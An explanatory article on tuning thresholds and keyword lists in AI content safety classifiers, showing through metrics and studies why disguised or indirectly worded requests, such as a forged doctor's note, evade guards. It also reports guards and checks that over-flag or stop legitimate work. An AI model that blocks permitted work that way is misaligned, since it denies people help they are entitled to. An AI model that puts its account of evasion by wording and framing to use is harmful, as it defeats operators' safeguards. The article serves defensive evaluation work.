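# The limits of tuning thresholds and keyword lists in content safety classifiers when harmful requests are disguised

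## What a content safety classifier does and what can be tuned

A content safety classifier is a program that checks whether a request to an AI model, or the model's response, is harmful. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run such classifiers alongside the model that answers users. The classifier, which researchers often call a guard, is a separate and usually smaller model. Most guards give each text a risk score, which is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful, and flag the text if its score passes a chosen cut-off, called the decision threshold. A keyword list is a simpler filter that flags any text containing one of the words, phrases or patterns people have put on it.

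An operator, meaning the company or developer who deploys the model, can change the settings of both tools in minutes. Adjusting them is the obvious first thing to try when a harmful request gets through or the guard stops a harmless one, but it may not help when the sender has worded the request to hide its purpose.

The usual reason for having guards is that safety training teaches the answering model to refuse harmful requests, but the model does not refuse reliably (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). From the outside, a block by a guard and a refusal by the model can look alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sends developers the same "refusal" signal in both cases and adds a field that names the classifier when a classifier caused the block.

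### One request from start to finish

In a mild case, an employee who skipped work on Monday without being ill asks an assistant to write a doctor's note. The operator's rules forbid forged documents.

The input check runs before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run on every request and cover stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the typed message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger them.

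If the request passes, the model starts to answer and the output check begins. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two Anthropic designs for this check. In the older system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the response without seeing the prompt. The newer system uses an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then judges the response together with the prompt, in small batches as the model produces it. A response that looks innocent alone may look harmful alongside the prompt. Software agents, which use tools as well as answering, need more checkpoints. Microsoft's Foundry platform, which hosts models for other companies' applications, supports checks on the user's input, the agent's proposed tool calls, the tools' results, and the final output.

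Running a large classifier on all of this takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen everything with a classifier that needs less and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. For the user, a flag at the first stage only means a second check, so the designers can make that stage flag exchanges very readily. The employee's request may have to pass two thresholds, and if it does, only the second determines whether he gets his note.

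Providers handle flagged requests differently. Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error that names the category of harm. Anthropic re-runs many flagged requests on a less capable model and shows the user a notice, but blocks others outright, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to the older GPT-5.2. Some actions apply to the whole account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, users can temporarily lose access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Human review and warnings come before the company cuts off an individual user, and users can appeal.

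These differences matter for tuning because the action determines how much a mistake harms the user. A wrongly flagged user loses far more from a week without access than from a slightly weaker answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards around its Astra model, acknowledges that the company's checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

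### Kinds of checker

A keyword list is the simplest control. It produces only a match or no match, without a score. Operators on Microsoft's platform can apply one to prompts, responses or both, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* mentions a ready-made profanity list.

Developers build a text classifier by training a language model on many texts with labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". For each new text, the classifier outputs a probability for the "unsafe" label, which serves as the risk score. Llama Guard 3 from Meta, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba are public examples. Some products report a grade instead of a probability. Microsoft, for example, rates content as safe, low, medium or high severity for each of four harms (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), none of which covers the employee's forged note.

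A policy-reasoning classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, would handle that gap differently. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the classifier reasons about how they apply to the text before giving a verdict. An operator who wants to forbid forged medical notes adds a sentence to the policy. This reasoning takes more computing power, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* adds that the model may not always outperform conventional classifiers.

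An activation probe does not read the text at all. As a language model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers from the protected model. In the simplest linear form, which Cunningham and colleagues start from, the score is

p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ stands for the activations at the current token, w for a list of learned weights, b for a learned constant, and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then average the sum inside the brackets over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one token with a freakishly high reading does not condemn a whole exchange. Since the protected model computes its activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run. Probes are no longer just a laboratory tool. The acknowledgements of *Building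 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credit a Google team with adding them to production versions of the Gemini models, and OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) describes the filter formally. A user sends a prompt u, and a frozen model produces a response r. A classifier scores the pair (u, r), and if the score reaches a threshold τ, the filter replaces r with a standard refusal.

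Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag fewer texts, which is easy to get backwards. Abdulkadir tests a "mild" filter with a threshold (τ) of 0.5 and a "strict" one with a threshold of 0.8, so the "strict" filter is the more permissive. Microsoft seems to make the same mistake when it advises operators to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds", since the strictest setting on its scale filters content from low severity upwards.

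Any threshold divides texts into four groups. Suppose a day's traffic contains 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 (false positives) | 9,900 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, here 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 70 out of 170, or about 41%. So most of the texts this guard flags are harmless, even though its false-positive rate is only 1%.

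Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 arrived instead of 100, the same guard at the same threshold would catch about 7 of them and raise the same 100 false alarms, so precision would drop below 7%. Recall and the false-positive rate would not change. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless when harmful requests are this rare. The guard in the table scores 98.7%, while a guard that flagged nothing would score 99.0%.

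Companies that monitor live traffic often cannot tell which requests were harmless, so they report a flag rate, the share of all requests that the classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues' production system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

All these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier with a high AUROC can still have very low recall at a given threshold. If every harmful text scores above 95% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But if the threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless texts, every harmful text falls below it and recall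 is zero. Real guards are not this extreme, but Karne finds a milder form of the same mismatch in several of them.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Probability calibration means making scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful. Both Karne and Cunningham et al. instead use "calibrate" to mean choosing the threshold. A guard can have well-calibrated probabilities and a badly chosen threshold, or the reverse.

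Karne also argues that overall recall gives guards credit for catching requests that the protected model would have refused anyway, which adds no protection. Recall on answered requests, the harmful ones that the model would comply with if no classifier stopped them, is a more demanding test. To identify these requests, Karne draws eight responses from the model to each request and counts it as answered if at least one response complies.

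### Words, framing and purpose

The employee can ask for his note in more than one way:

- Blunt: "Forge a doctor's note so I can lie to my boss about Monday."
- Plain: "Write me a doctor's note for Monday. I wasn't ill."
- Indirect: "Work wants a doctor's note for Monday and I never saw a doctor. What would one normally say?"

The sender wants the same thing in every version, but the versions differ in explicitness, which Karne defines as how directly the wording states the aim, independent of what the sender is requesting. A keyword list containing "forge" and "lie" stops only the blunt version, because the others use neither word. In the plain version, the admission is right next to the request. In the indirect version, a reader has to infer the aim from two facts.

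Framing is the setting around a request, such as fiction, research or a hypothetical case. The employee could ask for the note as a prop for a short film, which changes the story around the request but not the document requested. Framing doesn't have to soften the wording, since the employee can ask for a film prop and still state openly that the note is a forgery.

A text reveals the sender's purpose, meaning what they intend to do with the answer, only as far as the sender lets it. If the indirect version were cut down to the bare question of what a doctor's note normally says, a new receptionist at a clinic could have sent the same text as the employee, and any classifier that reads only the text must treat the two identically. The full indirect version is different because it still contains a clue to the employee's purpose, which a better classifier might learn to detect.

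*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, draws a related distinction for abusive language. Overt hostility is relatively easy to detect, while implicit hostility may depend on context, the target or shared knowledge. But an abusive speaker usually wants the target to understand, whereas a sender with adversarial intent deliberately hides a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the serious form of this, in which skilled actors make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research.

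### What an operator can change without retraining

The threshold is the most familiar setting. On Microsoft's platform, operators set it for each of the four harms, with separate settings for prompts and responses. By default, the platform filters content rated medium or high severity. Operators can make this stricter or looser on their own, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or set them to annotate only, which records the verdict and lets the content through.

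Category switches turn whole detectors on or off. For example, the detector for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) is on by default, and the detector for personal information is off. Operators can also add or edit word lists. With a policy-reasoning classifier, they can rewrite the policy, which gives them much more freedom than changing a threshold.

Retraining a classifier is different from tuning it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 was passing about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company achieved this by rewriting the rules behind the classifier, generating new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Operators who use another company's classifier normally can't do this.

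Changing a threshold does not change any text's score. Suppose a guard gives the blunt request for a doctor's note 0.97, the plain one 0.85 and the indirect one 0.30 (invented figures again). A threshold of 0.5 stops the blunt and plain versions. Lowering it to 0.25 also stops the indirect one, along with every harmless text that scores between 0.25 and 0.5. Adding words to a keyword list causes a similar problem, because the words left in the indirect version are "work", "doctor" and "Monday", which are common in harmless texts. How well these settings catch a disguised request therefore depends on how many harmless texts share its score, and on whether it must still contain a word that is rare in harmless texts.

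## How the decision threshold is set

A guard usually comes with a decision threshold of 0.5, which applies unless the operator changes it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, gives a reason to reconsider that default. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, at a threshold of about 0.1, and their scores fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard, which kept flagging too much.

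An operator needs a score before there is any threshold to move, and many guards answer with a word. The usual way round this is to take the two numbers, called logits, that the guard computes for "safe" and "unsafe" just before it picks one, and turn them into a probability:

p = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

*TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local language setting, also derives its scores from the probability of the guard's first token. Some guards don't expose these probabilities. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with a judge that returns only "block" or "pass", so the operator can only rewrite the judge's instructions and measure again how many attacks it misses and how many harmless requests it passes.

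### Fixing the false-positive rate

One method sets the threshold by the share of harmless requests the operator is willing to flag. The operator runs the guard on requests known to be harmless and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. With 10,000 requests and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. This method needs no harmful examples, which is convenient because operators have plenty of ordinary traffic and few confirmed attacks. However, it doesn't control recall, the share of harmful requests the guard catches.

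The size of the sample limits how low the target false alarm rate can go. At a target of 1%, a fresh batch of 10,000 requests from the same traffic would produce 100 false alarms, give or take about 10. At a target of 0.01%, a single request in a sample of 10,000 would determine the threshold, and the false alarm rate on a fresh batch could easily be double the target or zero.

The sample also has to resemble the traffic that the guard will handle. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method that scores the risk of a whole conversation. With a threshold of 0.018, chosen on one dataset, the method flagged all 120 harmless conversations taken from elsewhere. It flagged none with thresholds of 0.643 and 0.994, which were chosen on two versions of another dataset.

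Even a guard that meets its target exactly can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the guard has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 900 harmful requests but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%, so a reviewer would open about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. To reach a precision of 50% at the same recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. Raising the threshold that far lowers recall unless nearly all harmful texts score well above the harmless ones, and disguised requests may not score that high.

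An operator can also choose the recall first and set the threshold to achieve it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful text, so that the guard misses none of the harmful texts in the data. For the forged doctor's note, that threshold would be 0.30, the invented score of the indirect version. The threshold applied to every request therefore depends on the best-disguised example in the collection. The method also doesn't guarantee that the guard will catch a new disguise, which might score 0.20.

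### Maximising F1

Researchers with labelled data, harmful and harmless, often try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In terms of counts this is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. True negatives do not appear in it. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and since precision depends on how common harmful texts are, so does the winning threshold. Take the guard from the million requests and give it a second, higher threshold, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%:

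| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if half the texts are harmful | F1 if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 0.05% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The best threshold is lower for a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts than for realistic traffic, where harmful texts are much rarer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found its best F1, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60, but 720 of its 970 prompts were harmful, a far larger share than an ordinary chatbot receives.

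In the same study, the effect of the threshold depended heavily on the choice of harmful examples. Its classifier, Jev, scored requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, so high that hardly any of them got an answer over a wide range of thresholds. The harmful requests in XSTest, a set that pairs them with harmless lookalikes, scored lower on average, and the threshold made much more difference. Someone who tuned on AdvBench alone would conclude that almost any threshold works. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* adds that the best threshold for sorting prompts need not be the one that leaves the fewest harmful answers. Part of the reason must be that the answering model refuses some requests on its own, which is also Karne's objection to overall recall.

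F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. *AlignTree* (2025) uses a more general version:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula picked a threshold of 0.59, while the best value in a separate check was 0.6. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets its ordinary threshold using the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The index does not change with the share of harmful texts, but it also does not reflect the number of false alarms. In the table, the index is higher at the lower threshold (0.89 against about 0.70), whether that threshold produces ten false alarms or ten thousand.

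### A threshold for each category

Many guards give a separate score for each kind of harm, and a single threshold for all of them is rarely the best choice. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, using the case of social media platforms that buy scores from outside services for things like weapons or rude gestures. A score of 0.42 may be high for one detector and ordinary for another, because detectors distribute their scores differently.

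The platform first writes a rule that combines the detectors, such as "a child is present, and there is a weapon or physical violence" for a children's site. Son and colleagues then search for the thresholds that give the rule the highest recall while keeping its precision above a target, such as the precision of human moderators. To put the detectors on one scale, they replace each score with its rank among all scores from the same detector. They then adjust the thresholds by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes small steps in whichever direction improves the result. Because a yes-or-no verdict has no slope, they use a smooth curve near each threshold to calculate that direction. A penalty pushes the search back whenever precision drops below the target. The search takes a few seconds, and they report that it beat rules written by moderation experts as well as earlier methods.

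False alarms add up across categories. If a guard flags a text whenever any one of four detectors fires, and each has a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard can flag up to 4% of harmless texts. An operator who wants 1% overall has to divide that 1% among the four detectors. Separate thresholds let the operator assign most of it to the categories where a miss would do the most damage. They help less when a disguise lowers a request's score in every category.

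### Weighing the costs

Unlike these methods, the cost rule accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. It requires the score to be a calibrated probability p. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and let correct verdicts have zero cost.

If the guard flags the text, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. If it lets the text through, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

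p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP

and moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the same boundary as the point where the two expected costs are equal, and *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) credits the proof to Elkan. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. An operator who keeps the default of 0.5 on a calibrated guard therefore treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

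The rule can lead to a different threshold than F1 would. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 99, the lower threshold gives a total loss of 9,990 + 100 · 99 = 19,890 units over the million requests. The higher threshold gives about 500 + 300 · 99 = 30,200, and having no guard at all gives 99,000. The lower threshold is therefore better, even though its F1 on the same traffic was 0.15, compared with 0.64 for the higher threshold.

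A threshold of 0.01 is right only if the guard's probabilities fit the traffic. A guard trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts will give scores that are far too high for traffic in which 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the correction. If r is the ratio of harmful to harmless texts in training, r′ is the ratio in use, and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold moves from 0.5 to r / (r + r′). Here r is 1 and r′ is 1/999, so the threshold becomes 0.999. If the operator still treats missing a harmful request as 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the correction moves the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.91.

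The values of C_FN and C_FP are mostly guesses. Missing a request for a forged doctor's note does much less harm than missing one for help with a biological weapon, so the two need different values of C_FN, which is another argument for separate thresholds. The operator has more control over C_FP, since a flag that only triggers a second check has little effect on the user.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

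The standard measure of probability calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard's verdicts into M bins by confidence, the probability that the guard gives to its own verdict. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and then average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

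The sum runs over the bins, |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, acc is the share of verdicts in the bin that were right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 200 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 160 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.65, of which 65 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.80 and so a gap of 0.15, and the second has no gap, so the ECE is (200/300) · 0.15 = 0.10, or 10%.

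*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error of nine public guards on twelve datasets. Every guard's average error was above 10%, the level above which the paper treats calibration as poor. The lowest averages were 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

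ECE varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the harmful prompts of HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on AI models. On responses to jailbreaks, its ECE was 10.5% when the answering model was Llama 2 and 49.4% when it was Solar. An operator who replaces the answering model should therefore recheck the guard's threshold, even if the guard is unchanged.

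Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on prompts generated by jailbreak tools. WildGuard got an F1 of 92.8% on them but an ECE of 34.9%, so it mostly put the prompts on the right side of 0.5, but its probabilities were badly off. Calibration under attack was generally worse for prompts than for responses. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because jailbreaks shift prompts further from ordinary text than they shift responses. The cost rule depends on trustworthy probabilities, and the guards' probabilities were least trustworthy on text meant to get past them.

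Two small experiments in the same study suggest what influences the scores. In the first, Llama Guard gave a prompt consisting of a single space a 75.5% probability of being "safe". It gave the word "unsafe" alone a probability of 18.2%, though the word without context is not a request. In the second, the guards classified a blank response. Llama Guard 3 gave it an average "safe" probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score still depended largely on the prompt.

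### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling. It divides both logits by a number T before turning them into a probability:

p_T = e^(z(unsafe)/T) / (e^(z(unsafe)/T) + e^(z(safe)/T))

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. For example, T = 5 turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.71. Researchers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled texts.

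Temperature scaling works well on texts like those used to choose the temperature, T. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted T for six general-purpose models on half of a pool of test items and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. ECE fell to between about one-sixth and one-third of its original value. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which indicates heavy overconfidence. Liu and colleagues instead fitted T on XSTest alone and applied it to every benchmark. For Llama Guard, ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on the HarmBench prompts. For each of the six guards that judge prompts, average ECE changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. An operator who has no examples of future disguises is closer to this second case.

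Temperature scaling is monotone, so even a perfect fit would leave the texts ranked in the same order. Suppose the indirect request for a doctor's note scores 0.30 and a clinic receptionist's harmless question about such notes scores 0.35. With T = 2, the scores become 0.40 and 0.42. No threshold on the new scale flags the request without also flagging the question, because none did on the old scale.

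AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The trade-off between recall and false alarms doesn't change either, because every threshold on the new scale flags exactly the same texts as some threshold on the old one. The new scale gives the operator interpretable scores, so that 0.01 can stand for 1%.

Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections for a guard's overall bias towards "safe" or "unsafe". One estimates the bias from an empty input and the other from a batch of unlabelled texts. Unlike temperature scaling with the threshold at 0.5, these corrections can change verdicts. But with two classes, each correction multiplies every text's odds of being harmful by the same constant, which is equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. Changing the ranking requires an adjustment that differs between texts, such as a separate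 temperature for each category when the guard then compares the categories' scores.

### What better scores and automatic searches gain

Operators disagree about what counts as harmful and about how certain they want to be before flagging it. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests guards under three policies that define harm differently. Annotators, working from labels suggested by a language model, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses into five tiers from benign to extreme. A guard should flag everything above benign under the strict policy, tolerate the low tier under the moderate policy, and flag only the top two tiers under the loose policy. For each existing guard that exposed a score, Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy on held-out examples.

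Tuning helped some guards and hurt others. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's average F1 over the three policies rose from 69.6% with its built-in strict setting to 75.1%. WildGuard's fell from 71.3% to 70.8%, and that of BingoGuard, which grades severity in levels, fell from 75.7% to 74.2%. Two of the results look like artefacts of the F1 metric. Half the prompts are harmful under the strict policy, so flagging all of them gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.67%. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 48.28% to exactly that figure. Under the moderate policy, flagging every response gives an F1 of 54.55%, and WildGuard's fell from 77.54% to exactly that. In both cases the tuned threshold was apparently so low that the guard flagged everything. An operator who maximises F1 should check the false-positive rate before trusting the result.

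Ding and colleagues' own guard, FlexGuard, scores the severity of risk from 0 to 100. To create the training data, they had a large language model score existing safety data by a written rubric, then adjusted the scores so that texts labelled safe fell between 0 and 40 and those labelled unsafe between 40 and 100. They first trained FlexGuard to reproduce the scores and the reasoning behind them. A second round of training rewarded it for naming the right category and coming close to the right score.

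The operator can take thresholds from the rubric without tuning (20 for strict, 40 for moderate, 60 for loose) or search for the ones that give the best F1 on a few hundred labelled examples. On prompts, the rubric thresholds gave an average F1 of 80.3%, and the search raised this by 1.5 points to 81.8%. The best competitor, a general-purpose model called Doubao-1.8 with the policy written into its instructions, scored 77.3%.

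The larger gain came from the training scores. A version of the guard trained on plain safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.3%. Another version, trained on numbers that Ding and colleagues drew at random to match those labels, produced a continuous score but averaged only 64.6%. Training on the adjusted rubric scores raised the average to 77.9%, and the second round of training raised it to 81.8%. On public benchmarks with one fixed definition of harm, FlexGuard lost its advantage on prompts, averaging 84.0%, level with Qwen3Guard's loose setting and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4%.

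FlexGuard's rubric is a problem for disguised requests because it treats explicitness as part of severity. It adds points for clear intent, deducts points for vague wording, and puts "vague intent" in the band from 41 to 60. A dangerous request in vague wording may therefore get a middling score even when the guard works as intended, and it would probably pass at the loose threshold. The score is also a grade of severity, not a probability, so the cost rule does not apply to it directly.

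Abdulkadir automated the choice of settings. He first tested Mistral-7B-Instruct with all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes (off, or on at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8), using 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. He then gave the same choices to Optuna, a program that uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Optuna minimised a weighted sum in which the success rates of malware requests and jailbreaks had weights of 0.4 each, and the rate of flagged harmless exchanges and the delay had weights of 0.1 each. It tried 24 combinations on 10 requests of each kind, and Abdulkadir retested the best five in full. The search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time.

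The safety results are harder to interpret because the same classifier filtered the answers and judged whether the jailbreaks succeeded. The measured success rate was 98% with no protection and never fell below 88% in any combination that Abdulkadir lists. With the threshold at 0.5, however, a refusal had already replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more. Unless the classifier used a lower cut-off when judging, in most of the remaining "successes" the user must have received a refusal and the classifier must have reacted to the jailbreak prompt.

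Chance also affects the results. With no extra instructions, malware requests succeeded 44% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 38% at 0.8, even though raising the threshold can't block more of the same answers. With 50 requests, that difference of three successes means little, and a search that relies on such differences will partly be tuning to noise. The study shows that software can search for settings with few resources, but it is weak evidence of how much protection the chosen settings give.

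### Well-calibrated guards that miss

Hu's *Safety-Flag* puts calibration and misses side by side. It draws about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and gives the same items to general-purpose models and dedicated guards. The comparison with guards leaves out one benchmark, on everyday morality, which the guards were never meant to judge. At their built-in settings the results were:

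| | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are better calibrated than the average general-purpose model but miss far more harmful items. The pattern is clearer in OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7%, and the highest miss rate, 54.1%, of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranks. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones. Good calibration does not cause misses, though. Among the four guards, WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest ECE and also missed the least, although they had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

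A lower threshold would probably recover some of these misses. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raise few false alarms at their built-in settings, and they were the two guards whose F1 peaked at thresholds near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Other misses occur because a guard's policy doesn't cover the harm. ShieldGemma, whose policy names only four kinds of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers fourteen. Lowering the threshold is a poor way to fix gaps in a policy.

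Many operators use two thresholds, sending items that score between them to human reviewers and deciding the rest automatically. This helps only if the guard's confidence is low when its verdict is wrong. Hu tested this by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining items fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, which often gave wrong verdicts with high confidence. If a disguise leads the guard to classify a harmful request as harmless with high confidence, the request will not reach a reviewer.

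Hu compares the models by their weighted error, (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss, where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms equivalent to one miss. When at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo has the lowest weighted error among the general-purpose models, despite its misses. But with π at 5% and λ at 1, its weighted error is about 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for a guard that flags nothing. Such comparisons should always include this baseline.

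### Catches against false alarms

Lowering a classifier's threshold can never reduce false alarms, and raising it can never catch more harmful requests. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly that no guardrail can minimise risk while preserving usefulness and convenience. They tested commercial filters, public guards and general-purpose models on attacks and on harmless requests, including PHTest, a set of requests that only sound harmful. They all work at Enkrypt AI, which sells some of the guardrails they tested.

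Microsoft's Azure filter is the most extreme example in the test. It scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest, which measures false alarms, and would rank as the best product tested on that measure alone. Its F1 on SAGE, a set of generated attacks, was 0.010, which means a recall of about half a percent if every item in SAGE is harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with detailed instructions was at the other end, with 0.987 on SAGE and 0.867 on PHTest.

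Kumar and colleagues compare products at fixed settings and never vary a threshold, so their figures cannot show how much a stricter setting would improve Azure's result. Their comparison does show that an operator can change the trade-off between catches and false alarms by switching classifiers. Llama Guard scored higher than OpenAI's moderation service on both PHTest (0.971 against 0.896) and SAGE (0.897 against 0.835), but it took over a second per request, compared with less than a third of a second for the moderation service. On a collection of advanced jailbreaks, however, the moderation service scored higher (0.706 against 0.622).

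## How keyword lists are built and what they catch

A keyword list has no threshold, so the operator tunes it by changing the terms or the rules for matching them. A single match flags a text, so adding a term can flag more harmful texts and more harmless ones, but it can't clear a text that was already flagged.

### Collecting terms

Operators build keyword lists from requests that got past the guard, their own knowledge of the subject, and other people's lists. A borrowed list may have been made for a different purpose. For example, researchers have used one English list of "bad" words to clean web text for training language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that the list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

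Lists also need upkeep. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that the UT1 blocklists, which schools use to control internet access, held about 3.7 million records of adult sites. People and automated programs contribute to the lists, and the maintainer updates them two or three times a week. The possible phrasings of a harmful request are much harder to collect than web addresses, which are exact strings.

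### Normalising and matching

The program usually converts text to a standard form before looking for matches. It may convert capitals to lowercase, remove punctuation, and replace look-alike characters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", with a single character. Google lets operators ignore accents, so that "cafe" also matches "café".

Normalising can also create false matches. Suppose an operator lists "forge" to stop requests for forged doctor's notes, and the program deletes all spaces to catch words typed with spaces between the letters. The phrase "for general use" then becomes "forgeneraluse", which contains "forge".

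Operators also choose how much of a word has to match. Substring matching looks for the letters anywhere, so "forge" also matches "forget". Whole-word matching avoids that but misses "forged" and "forging". In *Denied words*, a small chatbot vendor's help page, a whole-word entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" but not "Cryptography". A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, can cover "forge", "forged" and "forging" while leaving out "forget".

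Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, part of a tool for building chatbots, uses substring matching by default. This kind of matching suits languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

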